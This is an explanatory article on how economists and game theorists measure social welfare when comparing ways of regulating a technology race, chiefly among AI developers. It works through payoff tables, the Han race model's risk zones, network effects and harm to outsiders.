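# How to measure social welfare when comparing ways of regulating a technology race

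## What it means to judge race regulation by social welfare

In a technology race, developers compete to reach a technology first, and the first gains much more than the rest. Governments can leave such a race alone or regulate it with rules, fines, rewards or agreements. To choose between these options, economists and game theorists predict what the developers will do under each one and compare the social welfare that results. Social welfare is a single number that combines the gains and losses of everyone the evaluator counts. Most of the recent work applies this method to artificial intelligence (AI), but it suits any race of this kind, such as one between two drug companies seeking the same patent.

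### Two companies and one prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a simple race game. Two players each run a company that is developing a technology. In every round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development, which one can picture as running safety tests or skipping them. A company that tests moves forward one step, and a company that skips moves 1.5. Each company also earns 1 point per round if both test and 2 points if both skip. If only one skips, it earns 2.4 points and the other earns 0.6. The race lasts nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 points, and if they tie, each gets 50.

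Skipping tests is risky because a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of this is p for a company that skipped its tests in every round. This example uses p = 0.3, which is within the range of values the experimenters used (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), and assumes that each company either tests in every round or skips in every round. A company's payoff is its gains minus its own costs. If both test, each expects 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 points. If both skip, each collects 9 × 2 + 50 = 68 points but has only a 70% chance of keeping them, so it expects 47.6. If one skips while its rival tests, the company that skips expects 0.7 × (9 × 2.4 + 100) = 85.1 points and the rival gets 5.4.

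| Own expected payoff (p = 0.3) | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 59 | 5.4 |
| Skip | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Each company expects more points from skipping testing than from testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip and each expects 47.6 points, although each would have expected 59 if both had tested. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. If one went back to testing while its rival skipped, its expected score would fall from 47.6 to 5.4. The game is also a social dilemma, because the choices that are best for each participant leave all of them worse off than another available outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a race between two rival economies in the same terms. In that race, work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, slows an economy down, so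 both economies cut it to the minimum.

The dilemma arises because each company ignores how its choice affects others. If both test and one switches to skipping, the switcher gains 26.1 points and its rival loses 53.6. The rival's loss is an externality, a gain or loss that a developer's choice causes to others and that the developer does not take into account. Fifty of those points are the rival's half of the prize, which simply goes to the switcher. The combined payoff still falls by 27.5, mainly because the winner now runs a 30 per cent risk of losing everything. Outside the laboratory, the loss often falls on people who are not in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems used to make intimate images of people without their consent. The harm to the victims is not part of the developer's cost of making the product.

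A regulatory regime is a set of rules, penalties, rewards or agreements under which the developers race. "No regulation" is one regime, and a fine of 45 points on any company that skips its tests is another. Under that fine, skipping would bring 40.1 points against a rival who tests and 2.6 against a rival who skips. Testing brings more in both cases, so both companies would test and neither would pay the fine. A fine of 30 points is less dependable because it makes skipping unprofitable only against a rival who tests. Against a rival who skips, skipping still brings more than testing (17.6 points versus 5.4). The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both companies test and one where both skip, and the companies may stay in the bad one, where both skip.

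Developers can also create a regime themselves, without a government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies that call with a model of two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed. In this model, faster progress in safety favours restraint. But under one assumption about how the danger grows, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

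To rank regimes, the evaluator needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's payoffs into one number. The most common rule is to add them up. If only the two companies are counted, the sum at p = 0.3 is 118 when both test, 95.2 when both skip, and 90.5 when one tests and the other skips. A rule that counts only the worse-off company's payoff would score that last outcome at 5.4. Adding payoffs cannot always rank regimes, however. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, each economy's payoff is its own capability minus its rival's capability times a rivalry coefficient. If that coefficient is 1, the two payoffs sum to zero whatever either economy does.

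The planner's optimum is the outcome that an imagined decision-maker would choose to maximize social welfare. In the game at p = 0.3, it is the outcome in which both companies test. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives such an optimum for two developers who could each deploy a technology that might ruin them both. Its planner deploys only when the technology's value exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost, π is the probability that deployment goes well, and D is the loss that ruin inflicts on each developer. The formula multiplies D by 2 because the planner counts both developers' losses. With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.9, the planner's threshold is 33.3. A developer that counts only its own loss would omit the 2 and have a threshold of 22.2. Fear of losing the race would lower that threshold further.

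### Why not count safe developers, products or accidents?

Payoffs are hard to observe. A regulator can more easily measure what share of developers do their safety work, how many products reach the market, or how many accidents happen. Each is a proxy, a quantity used in place of welfare on the assumption that the two move together. They often do, but each proxy can also improve while people on the whole become worse off, as even the two-company game shows.

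We compare no regulation with a safety mandate, which requires every developer to do the safety work. For now, we ignore the cost of enforcing the mandate and add up only the two companies' payoffs. In this game, steps of progress are the closest equivalent to finished products.

| | Companies that test | Expected setbacks | Steps of progress, both companies | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
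| p = 0.1, no regulation | 0 of 2 | 0.2 | 27 | 122.4 |
| p = 0.1, safety mandate | 2 of 2 | 0 | 18 | 118 |
| p = 0.3, no regulation | 0 of 2 | 0.6 | 27 | 95.2 |
| p = 0.3, safety mandate | 2 of 2 | 0 | 18 | 118 |

At p = 0.1, the mandate makes every company safe and eliminates setbacks, but it also makes the companies poorer. Together they give up 18 points of earnings to avoid a 10% chance of losing 68 points each, an expected loss of only 13.6 points in total. Welfare therefore falls by 4.4 points, but a regulator who judged the mandate by the number of safe developers or accidents would call it a success.

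At p = 0.3, the count of products is the misleading measure. The companies get 50% further without regulation, so a regulator who judged by progress would leave the race alone and lose 22.8 points of social welfare. The mandate raises social welfare once p exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 0.13, but the counts in the table don't show this threshold.

Accidents often hurt people outside the race too, and a welfare measure should put a figure on their losses rather than assume that fewer accidents are always better. If each setback in the game did outsiders more than 22 points of harm, the mandate would raise welfare at p = 0.1 as well, because preventing 0.2 setbacks at 22 points each exactly offsets the 4.4-point loss. An official who only counts accidents never has to state that figure, and in effect treats preventing one more accident as worth any loss of welfare elsewhere.

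Some models do allow the shortcut. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e measures how much each team would hate to see another win, and μ is the width of the range from which capabilities are drawn. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

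Armstrong and his co-authors judge these outcomes by the probability of disaster and don't compute total payoffs. Both measures rank the outcomes the same way when the number of teams and the level of enmity are fixed. In their model, the only downside of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, and some team always finishes, so a lower probability of disaster always means a higher total payoff.

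The shortcut fails when safety work uses up money or time that people value. One example is the Han race model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a repeated game in which developers choose between safe and unsafe development. If the risk is low enough in this model, developers as a group do best without safety work.

It can also fail in an ordinary market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single provider of a language model that sells access to several competing firms. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Tsoy compares the market's safety investment with the levels that would maximise the industry's profit and market welfare, a measure of economic outcomes that includes consumers. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, but a strict one also cuts profits, which might slow adoption or drive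 the provider out. A count of safe products would leave out the customers who then go without. Competition generally leads the firms that buy access to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little.

### Where the practice comes from

The oldest models of technology races concern patents and the timing of market entry. Fernández Domingos and Han trace them to Loury (1979) and Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), who showed that competition can speed up innovation and push firms to move early. The planner's optimum comes from welfare economics, which ranks policies by the well-being of a whole society.

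Another line of work began in biology in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price published a mathematical treatment of contests between animals (Han 2022, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*). Their work grew into evolutionary game theory, which replaces the perfectly calculating player with a population in which successful behaviour spreads. For decades, researchers in the field mostly asked how to get people to cooperate. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, argue that they should aim for welfare instead, because the incentives that produce cooperation have costs of their own. Two years later, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) still described welfare as largely missing from models of outside intervention.

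Formal models of AI races multiplied after a journal published the paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, and they draw on both traditions. They are still a limited basis for policy. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) find few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulation. They also object that most of the models assume the winner takes everything, although open and proprietary AI systems coexist in the market, and that the models ignore the users whose trust affects how fast the technology spreads. Both objections matter for welfare, because a smaller prize for the winner changes what developers do, and users are among the people whose gains and losses an evaluator might want to count.

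### The steps of an evaluation

1. **Predict what developers do under each regime.** A payoff table does not settle this by itself. The volunteers of Fernández Domingos and Han often chose unsafe development even at p = 0.9, and were more likely to choose it after their rival had just done so.
2. **Decide whose gains and losses count, and how to add them up.** In the game above, 22 points of harm to outsiders per setback were enough to tip the verdict.
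3. **Choose a benchmark.** The evaluator can compare a regime with no regulation, with the planner's optimum, or with the best outcome that a real regulator could bring about.
4. **Choose how to count time.** If skipping safety work shortens the race, welfare per year and welfare per race can rank the same two regimes differently.
5. **Put a value on the chance of catastrophe.** Some losses are too large, or too final, for the evaluator to treat as one more deduction from a company's earnings.
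6. **Subtract what the regulation itself costs.** Inspectors need salaries, rewards need a budget, and fines hurt those who pay them.
7. **Compare the regimes when the risk is unknown.** The mandate above gains 22.8 points if p is 0.3 and loses 4.4 if p is 0.1, and a regulator may have to decide without knowing which it is.
8. **Fill the model with measured values.** The evaluator replaces assumed speeds, prizes and risks with evidence wherever there is any, and checks whether the ranking of the regimes survives.

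## Predicting what developers do under each regime

In the two-company game at p = 0.3, skipping tests gave each company a higher payoff whatever its rival did, so the payoff table was enough to predict the outcome. At higher risks, the better choice can depend on what rivals do, and then the table alone is not enough to predict what companies will do. The Han race model handles this by describing how behaviour spreads through a population of developers who watch each other and copy what works.

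### The rounds and the prize

Han and colleagues start with two developers who each need W steps of progress to reach the technology. In every round, each chooses safe or unsafe development. A safe developer pays c for safety work and moves one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves s steps, so it finishes in W/s rounds instead of W. The two also share a market worth b each round, in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first takes the prize B, and developers who finish together split it.

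Unsafe development carries two risks. Customers may find out about the skipped safety work, with detection probability q (written p_fo in the papers), and the developer then earns nothing that round. A disaster may also wipe out everything the developer has gained. The disaster probability is p for a developer that always skips safety work and p/2 for one that skips it half the time.

The running example sets c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, with no detection (q = 0). One round then pays the same points as a round of the experiment described earlier:

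| Own choice, rival's choice | Payoff in one round | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | −c + b/2 | 1 |
| Safe, unsafe | −c + (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, safe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | (1 − q²)b/2 | 2 |

Developers in the model follow one of three strategies for the whole race: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safely, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. Each entry in the averaged payoff matrix is a developer's total payoff from the rounds and the prize, divided by the number of rounds. (Averaging per round rather than per race has its own consequences, which belong with the counting of time.) In the matrix, SS stands for the round payoff of a safe developer facing a safe one, SU for that of a safe developer facing an unsafe one, and so on.

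| Payoff per round to | against always safe | against always unsafe | against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + SS | SU | B/(2W) + SS |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/W + US) | (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + UU) | (1 − p)[sB/W + (s/W)(US + (W/s − 1)UU)] |
| Conditionally safe | B/(2W) + SS | (s/W)(SU + (W/s − 1)UU) | B/(2W) + SS |

Two safe developers split the prize after W rounds, which is worth B/(2W) per round to each. An unsafe developer who faces a safe one takes the whole prize in fewer rounds, which is worth sB/W per round, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. A conditionally safe developer also loses the prize to an unsafe rival. It switches to unsafe work after one round, but by then it is half a step behind and never catches up.

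Han and colleagues give the formulas and plot the outcomes. We calculated the running example's numbers here and below, except where we cite a source. At p = 0.6, two safe developers each earn 50 + 1 = 51 per round, and two unsafe developers each earn 0.4 × (75 + 2) = 30.8. When a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the unsafe developer earns 0.4 × (150 + 2.4) = 60.96 and the safe one earns 0.6.

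### How behaviour spreads

Picture 100 developers who race against one another in pairs. From time to time one of them, A, compares its average payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another developer, B, picked at random. It then copies B's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule, borrowed from statistical physics. β sets how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 50 per cent, whatever the payoffs, and at a very high β a developer nearly always copies whoever earns more. With p = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a population of 50 safe and 50 unsafe developers, the safe ones earn 25.5 on average and the unsafe ones 46.0. A safe developer who looks at an unsafe one therefore switches with a probability of 89 per cent, and an unsafe developer who looks at a safe one switches with a probability of 11 per cent.

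Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, which biologists call a mutation. Han and colleagues assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next one appears. The population is therefore nearly always uniform. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over after a single developer adopts it. One can use these probabilities to calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run.

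The stationary distribution supplies the weights for social welfare. In their paper on cooperation and welfare, Han and colleagues define it as

SW = Σ (total payoff in state n × share of time spent in state n)/N,

where the sum runs over all possible states of the population and N is the number of players. The result is an average payoff per developer, and only developers count (harm to outsiders needs an extra term). With rare mutation, the formula reduces to a weighted average over uniform populations. Suppose the developers at p = 0.6 are all either always safe or always unsafe and imitate weakly, with β = 0.001. The population then spends about 88 per cent of its time all-unsafe and 12 per cent all-safe, and welfare is 0.88 × 30.8 + 0.12 × 51, or about 33. At β = 0.1, the value that Han and colleagues mostly use, the all-safe share is too small to notice and welfare is 30.8.

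Often there is no need to compute the whole distribution, because a shortcut shows which of two strategies will prevail. A strategy is risk-dominant if it takes over a population of its rival more easily than the reverse. In a large population, strategy A is risk-dominant over B when

payoff of A against A + payoff of A against B > payoff of B against A + payoff of B against B.

A must earn more than B when the population is split evenly between them. At p = 0.6, safe development scores 51 + 0.6 = 51.6 and unsafe development scores 60.96 + 30.8 = 91.76, so unsafe development wins.

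### Three levels of risk, three zones

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.92 | 60.96 | 15.24 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Behaviour that takes over | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Welfare with no regulation | 61.6 | 30.8 | 51 |
| Zone | innovation | dilemma | compliance |

At p = 0.6, a population of safe developers would earn 51 each, but it can't last. The first developer to skip safety work earns 60.96, others copy it, and welfare falls to about 31. At p = 0.2, developers also abandon safety work, but everyone gains because the benefit of extra speed outweighs the losses from occasional disasters.

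At p = 0.9, safe and unsafe populations both resist change. One unsafe developer among safe ones earns 15.24 while the others earn about 50, and one safe developer among unsafe ones earns 0.6 while the others earn about 7.8. But safe developers earn more than unsafe ones once they make up about 17 per cent of the population, so random copying will carry an unsafe population above that threshold far sooner than it will carry a safe population below it. At p = 0.7 the threshold is 81 per cent, and unsafe development has the advantage.

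The borders between the zones follow from two comparisons. All-safe beats all-unsafe for the group when

B/(2W) + SS > (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + UU).

In a short race the prize is much larger than the round payoffs, so one can drop SS and UU. Dividing both sides by B/(2W) then gives 1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s.

For the behaviour that takes over, the risk-dominance condition is

B/(2W) + SS + SU > (1 − p)(3sB/(2W) + US + UU).

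If we again drop the round payoffs, the condition becomes p > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so the unsafe developer's shares add up to three times as much. In a short race, conditionally safe developers face the same threshold, because losing one round means losing the prize.

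With s = 1.5, the borders are 0.33 and 0.78 (0.338 and 0.775 if the round payoffs are kept). Developers skip safety work in the innovation zone, below the lower border, and do it in the compliance zone, above the upper border. In both zones, their choice is best for the group. Individual and group interests conflict only in the dilemma zone between the two borders, which is also the only zone where a regime can raise welfare by changing what developers do. A single rule for all three zones would do harm in the innovation zone.

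A larger speed advantage raises both borders and narrows the dilemma zone, whose width is 2/(3s). If skipping safety work tripled a developer's speed, the borders would be 0.67 and 0.89, and p = 0.6 would fall in the innovation zone, with 60.8 for unsafe developers and 51 for safe ones. A regulator needs to know both p and s to tell which zone a race is in.

### What a regime changes in the model

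Each regime changes the payoffs, so the evaluator repeats the same steps with the new matrix. Detection is the simplest regime to try because the model already includes it, but it has almost no effect in the short race. If customers catch every unsafe developer in every round (q = 1) at p = 0.6, two unsafe developers each earn 30 instead of 30.8, and an unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe one instead of 60.96. Unsafe development still takes over, and welfare is slightly lower than before. In this model, a detected developer loses its sales but can still win the prize, which makes up nearly all of the payoff in a short race. Han and colleagues also let customers shun a developer for many rounds after a detection, and find that this makes no difference in a short race either.

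An agreement to share the prize addresses the source of the pressure to develop unsafely. Han and colleagues' review of AI race models mentions one such proposal, the Windfall Clause, which aims to share extraordinary AI profits more broadly. In our simpler version, two developers agree to split the prize equally whoever wins, and a disaster at the winner destroys it. At p = 0.6, an unsafe developer facing a safe one then earns 0.4 × (75 + 2.4) = 30.96, and the safe one earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 75 = 30.6. Two safe developers still earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones 30.8 each. Safe development now scores 81.6 in the risk-dominance comparison and unsafe development 61.76, so safe development takes over and welfare rises to 51. The agreement doesn't require anyone to inspect safety work, but someone has to make the winner pay. Fines and rewards alter the matrix in the same way, but they have costs of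 their own.

### When the race is long

With W = 1,000,000 rounds and everything else unchanged, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per round, and developers live off the market. The payoffs at p = 0.4 with no detection are then, to a close approximation:

| Payoff per round to | against always safe | against always unsafe | against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
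| Always unsafe | 1.44 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Conditionally safe | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The group does best when everyone skips safety work, which yields 1.2, compared with 1 when everyone is safe. Yet conditionally safe developers beat unsafe ones in the risk-dominance comparison, by 1 + 2 = 3 to 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. At β = 0.1, we calculate that the population spends about 73 per cent of its time conditionally safe, 13 per cent always safe and 14 per cent always unsafe, which gives welfare of about 1.03. Unlike in the short race, developers are more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking here.

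When the prize is negligible and there is no detection, safe development is best for the group if p > 2c/b (0.5 in the example), and conditionally safe behaviour beats unsafe behaviour if p > c/b (0.25). The reversed dilemma therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.5, where conditionally safe behaviour beats unsafe behaviour even though safe development is not best for the group. If only race length varies, we calculate that the ordinary dilemma changes to the reversed one at roughly 9,000 rounds. This is close to the paper's estimate, based on its graphs, that the long race begins at about 10,000 rounds.

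Stricter detection ends the conflict only by eliminating the better outcome, which was worth 1.2. If q rises to 0.5 at p = 0.4, unsafe developers earn 0.9 and safe ones still earn 1, so developers now choose the best remaining outcome for the group. This is why Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in the reversed dilemma. Where the probability of disaster is high, they find that a moderate level of monitoring gives the highest welfare.

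The reversal is open to doubt because it depends on the 2 points that a conditionally safe developer earns against an unsafe one, and that matrix entry omits the factor of 1 − p. This developer skips safety work in every round after the first, so by the model's own rule its risk of disaster should be close to p. Including the factor lowers the entry from 2 to 1.2, and unsafe development then wins by 2.4 to 2.2. The condition for conditionally safe behaviour to prevail becomes p > 2c/b, which is also the condition for safety to be best for the group, so the conflict disappears. Han and colleagues find the same condition in a variant where a disaster also wipes out the rival's earnings, and report that the long-race dilemma vanishes in that variant. In the short race the missing factor hardly matters, because the entry is only about 2 points and the prize is worth 50 or more. The case for encouraging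 risk in long races is therefore much weaker than the case for encouraging safety in short ones.

### More competitors

Han and colleagues extend the model to N developers racing at once. The lower border in the short race stays at 1 − 1/s, since extra competitors shrink everyone's share of the prize equally. The upper border moves because a safe developer wins a share of the prize, B/N, only if all N are safe, while an unsafe developer shares it only with other unsafe ones. An unsafe developer therefore gets the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N. Adding up these cases gives p > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For N = 2 this is the earlier formula.

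| Developers in the race | Dilemma zone when s = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

At p = 0.9, developers settle on safety without regulation when there are two of them, but not when there are five. In the race with five, none are safe and each earns 3.1 per round, whereas each would earn 19.8 if all were safe. A regime that makes no difference with two developers can therefore be very valuable once three more have entered.

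In the long race, extra competitors widen the range of risks that produce the reversed dilemma. Each developer still pays c for safety, but all of them now share a market of size b, so safety is best for the group only when p > Nc/b. Conditionally safe behaviour still prevails from p = c/b upwards. With b = 6, the dilemma covers risks from 0.17 to 0.33 for two developers and from 0.17 to 0.83 for five. These figures depend on the same missing disaster factor as before.

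### Uneven networks

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Real firms compete in some markets and stay out of others, and a few compete almost everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places up to about 1,000 always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks. Each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and copies neighbours by the Fermi rule.

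On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the simulations gave almost the same results as in a fully mixed population, and having eight neighbours made no real difference. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many links and most have few, unsafe development became rarer across nearly the whole short-race dilemma zone. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another. The dilemma zone shrank but did not vanish, so Cimpeanu and colleagues still see a need for regulation in short races.

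A rough calculation suggests why hubs matter. At p = 0.6, a safe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 50 × 51 = 2,550 per round. If it turns unsafe, it earns 3,048 at first, but its neighbours see this large total and copy it, and the hub's income falls to 50 × 30.8 = 1,540. A hub that stays safe keeps its income, so its neighbours still have reason to copy it. This result depends on summing payoffs over all links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of neighbours, as if every link cost something to maintain, the networks behaved much like the even ones.

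They also tested a targeted regime in which the best-connected developers, the hubs, commit to safety whatever happens. In the short race at p = 0.5, this cut unsafe development sharply, and most of the effect came from the hubs. At p = 0.1, where skipping safety is better for the group, unsafe development declined more gradually, so a few committed hubs did little damage to welfare. In the long race, committing only the largest hub out of 1,000 developers usually led everyone to develop safely, even where that lowered welfare.

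Their graphs show the share of unsafe developers, which is an imperfect guide to welfare. At p = 0.6, a safe and an unsafe developer together earn 60.96 + 0.6 = 61.56, practically the same as two unsafe ones (61.6). Welfare improves only in races where both developers are safe. If half the developers are safe and they meet at random, both are safe in a quarter of races. Average welfare per developer is then about 36, well below the midpoint of 41 between all-safe and all-unsafe.

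### Where a Nash analysis gives a different answer

In the short running example, there are two developers, and each is either always safe or always unsafe. Both being unsafe is a Nash equilibrium (neither gains by switching alone) for any p below 0.992, and both being safe is an equilibrium for any p above 0.665. Up to 0.665, both being unsafe is the only equilibrium, which matches the Han race model's prediction.

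When p is above 0.665, safe and unsafe development are both Nash equilibria, so the equilibrium concept alone can't predict which will occur. Some analysts assume that the players will find the equilibrium that is better for all of them. At p = 0.7 that assumption gives safe development, a welfare of 51 and no case for regulation. The evolutionary calculation gives unsafe development and a welfare of 23.1, so a regime that made everyone safe would raise welfare by 27.9 per developer per round. A cautious analyst who plans for the worse equilibrium makes the opposite error at p = 0.9, expecting a welfare of 7.7 when imitation leads to 51 without regulation. Under the prize-sharing agreement, unsafe development by both developers remains an equilibrium by a margin of 0.2 points, so a strict Nash analysis could not establish that the agreement works.

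The predictions also disagree, in a different way, for the long race at p = 0.4. Under the printed matrix, no uniform population is in equilibrium, because unsafe developers can enter a conditionally safe population and conditionally safe developers can enter an unsafe one. The equilibrium is a mix of 80 per cent conditionally safe and 20 per cent unsafe developers, where both earn 1.2. The evolutionary figure was lower, at 1.03, because rare mutation keeps returning the population to uniform states. With more frequent mutation, the population could stay near the mix.

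The better method depends on how many developers are in the race. In a crowded industry, developers plausibly copy whoever is succeeding. With two or three developers, there is hardly anyone to copy, and they may reason about each other's plans or talk to each other, which favours looking at the equilibria. Between 0.665 and 0.775, the evaluator should report both answers, because the conclusion about regulation depends on the method.

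The two methods can agree and still be wrong about people. For their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han worked out both predictions with four strategies: the three above and one that starts unsafe and then copies its rival. The equilibria are unsafe when the maximum disaster probability is 0.1 or 0.6, and conditionally safe when it is 0.9. The evolutionary model with strong imitation follows the same pattern, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports its predictions as 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent unsafe choices at those three probabilities. The volunteers chose unsafe development 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. They responded to the increase from 0.1 to 0.6, but the sharp drop predicted at 0.9 did not occur.

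Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak (β = 0.01) and random experimentation more common to bring the model closer to the volunteers' behaviour. They chose these settings after seeing the data, so the fit describes the behaviour without testing the model. The strength of imitation still matters for welfare. In the running example at p = 0.9, imitation as weak as β = 0.001 leaves a population of always-safe and always-unsafe developers in the unsafe state about 20 per cent of the time, and welfare drops from 51 to 42. A regulator could then raise welfare even in the compliance zone, and Han and colleagues accept that encouraging safety there can help when developers imitate weakly.

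Language models depart from the prediction in another way. In a pilot with the language model Qwen, *Humans Are More Diverse* found no unsafe choices at any of the three risk levels when the prompt described a technology race. When the prompt told other stories with the same payoffs, the share of unsafe choices ranged from zero to about 33 per cent. The paper doesn't count this as a failed test, because the evolutionary model predicts how common strategies become over many rounds of imitation and the pilot sampled individual decisions. But a prediction based only on payoffs would have been the same for every story.

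## Deciding whose gains and losses count, and how to add them up

All the welfare figures so far for the Han race model, such as 51 for a population of safe developers, are averages over developers alone. The model includes customers only as a market worth b per round and leaves out people whom a disaster might injure. Han and colleagues describe their welfare test as checking whether development benefits both developers and users, but it compares only developers' payoffs.

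The average payoff is a common measure of social welfare in evolutionary game theory. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) uses it for people who collaborate in pairs, with or without generative AI. Averaging over players is a natural choice there because the players are the people whose welfare is in question. In a race model, the players are companies, so the average covers only them.

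The narrow measure, developers' average payoff, would be a fair approximation of social welfare if developers bore nearly all the damage from a disaster. Han and colleagues suggest in their review of the field that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first and most directly on developers and their immediate users, unlike the risks of nuclear arsenals. But the race model's average already omits those users, and the approximation gets worse as a disaster reaches more people.

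### Harm to bystanders

Suppose that a disaster in the running example also costs outsiders D points per developer and round. If everyone is unsafe, each developer expects 77(1 − p) points and outsiders expect to lose pD. If everyone is safe, each developer earns 51 and outsiders lose nothing. Counting both groups, safety is better when

51 > 77(1 − p) − pD, or p > 26/(77 + D).

At D = 77, outsiders lose as much as the developer, because the developer also loses its 77 points per round in the disaster. At D = 770, outsiders lose ten times as much as the developer.

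| Outsiders' loss D | Safety is better for the group above p = | Developers choose safety above p = | Developers choose safety above p =, if they must pay D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 77 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 770 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Counting outsiders makes the dilemma zone start at a much lower p, although no developer behaves differently. At p = 0.2, which is in the innovation zone if only developers count, unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, and a safety mandate would reduce that by 10.6. With D = 77, outsiders lose 15.4 on average, so the combined figure without the mandate is only 46.2, and the mandate raises welfare by 4.8. The mandate raises welfare whenever D is above 53. Leaving outsiders out amounts to setting D to zero, which is hard to defend as an estimate.

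The last column shows the results under a liability rule that makes developers compensate outsiders in full. The payment is a transfer, so the evaluator still subtracts the harm only once, but the harm now enters the developers' payoffs and makes them more careful. A dilemma zone remains because an unsafe developer still takes its safe rival's half of the prize without compensating it. The rule also has a practical weakness in this model, because by the time a developer owes compensation, it has lost its gains from the race and could pay only from other funds or through insurance bought in advance.

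### Why the shared-risk variant does not move the border

Han and colleagues mention that a disaster may affect other participants or society as a whole, and they analyse a variant with shared risk, in which a safe developer also loses a fraction γ of its payoff when an unsafe rival has a disaster. A safe developer who faces an unsafe one then earns SU × (1 − γp) instead of SU. In the running example, with p = 0.6 and γ = 1, this reduces its payoff from 0.6 points to 0.24.

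They report that the border between the innovation and dilemma zones stays where it was. This is because the border is found by comparing a population in which everyone is safe with one in which everyone is unsafe, and neither pairs a safe developer with an unsafe one. When two unsafe developers meet in the variant, each still suffers only from its own disasters. The result therefore shows that harm to safe rivals doesn't affect this border. It doesn't show whether harm to society would, because the variant leaves that out.

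The border does move if a disaster also destroys an unsafe rival's gains. With γ = 1 and independent disasters, each of two unsafe developers keeps its 77 points only if both escape disaster, so its expected payoff is 77(1 − p)² points. Safety is then better for the group when p is above 0.19 instead of 0.34. Developers also become somewhat more cautious, choosing safety when p is above 0.71 instead of 0.78.

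The long-race dilemma disappears when the risk is fully shared, and Han and colleagues find that this raises social welfare. The additional harm makes conditional safety less attractive, so more developers skip safety work, and between p = 0.25 and p = 0.5 an all-unsafe population has the higher average payoff. Adding a source of damage therefore raises measured welfare, partly because the all-unsafe payoff doesn't include that damage.

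### What users gain from speed

Counting more people does not always favour safety. Users may benefit from getting products sooner. An unsafe developer in the running example completes half a step more per round than a safe one. If users gain g points from each step, over and above what they pay, and keep those gains after a disaster, safety is better for the group when

p > (26 + 0.5g)/(77 + D).

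With g = 20 and no harm to outsiders (D = 0), the border rises from 0.34 to 0.47. With g = 20 and D = 77, it falls to 0.23. The effects of g and D cancel when D is about 1.5 times g.

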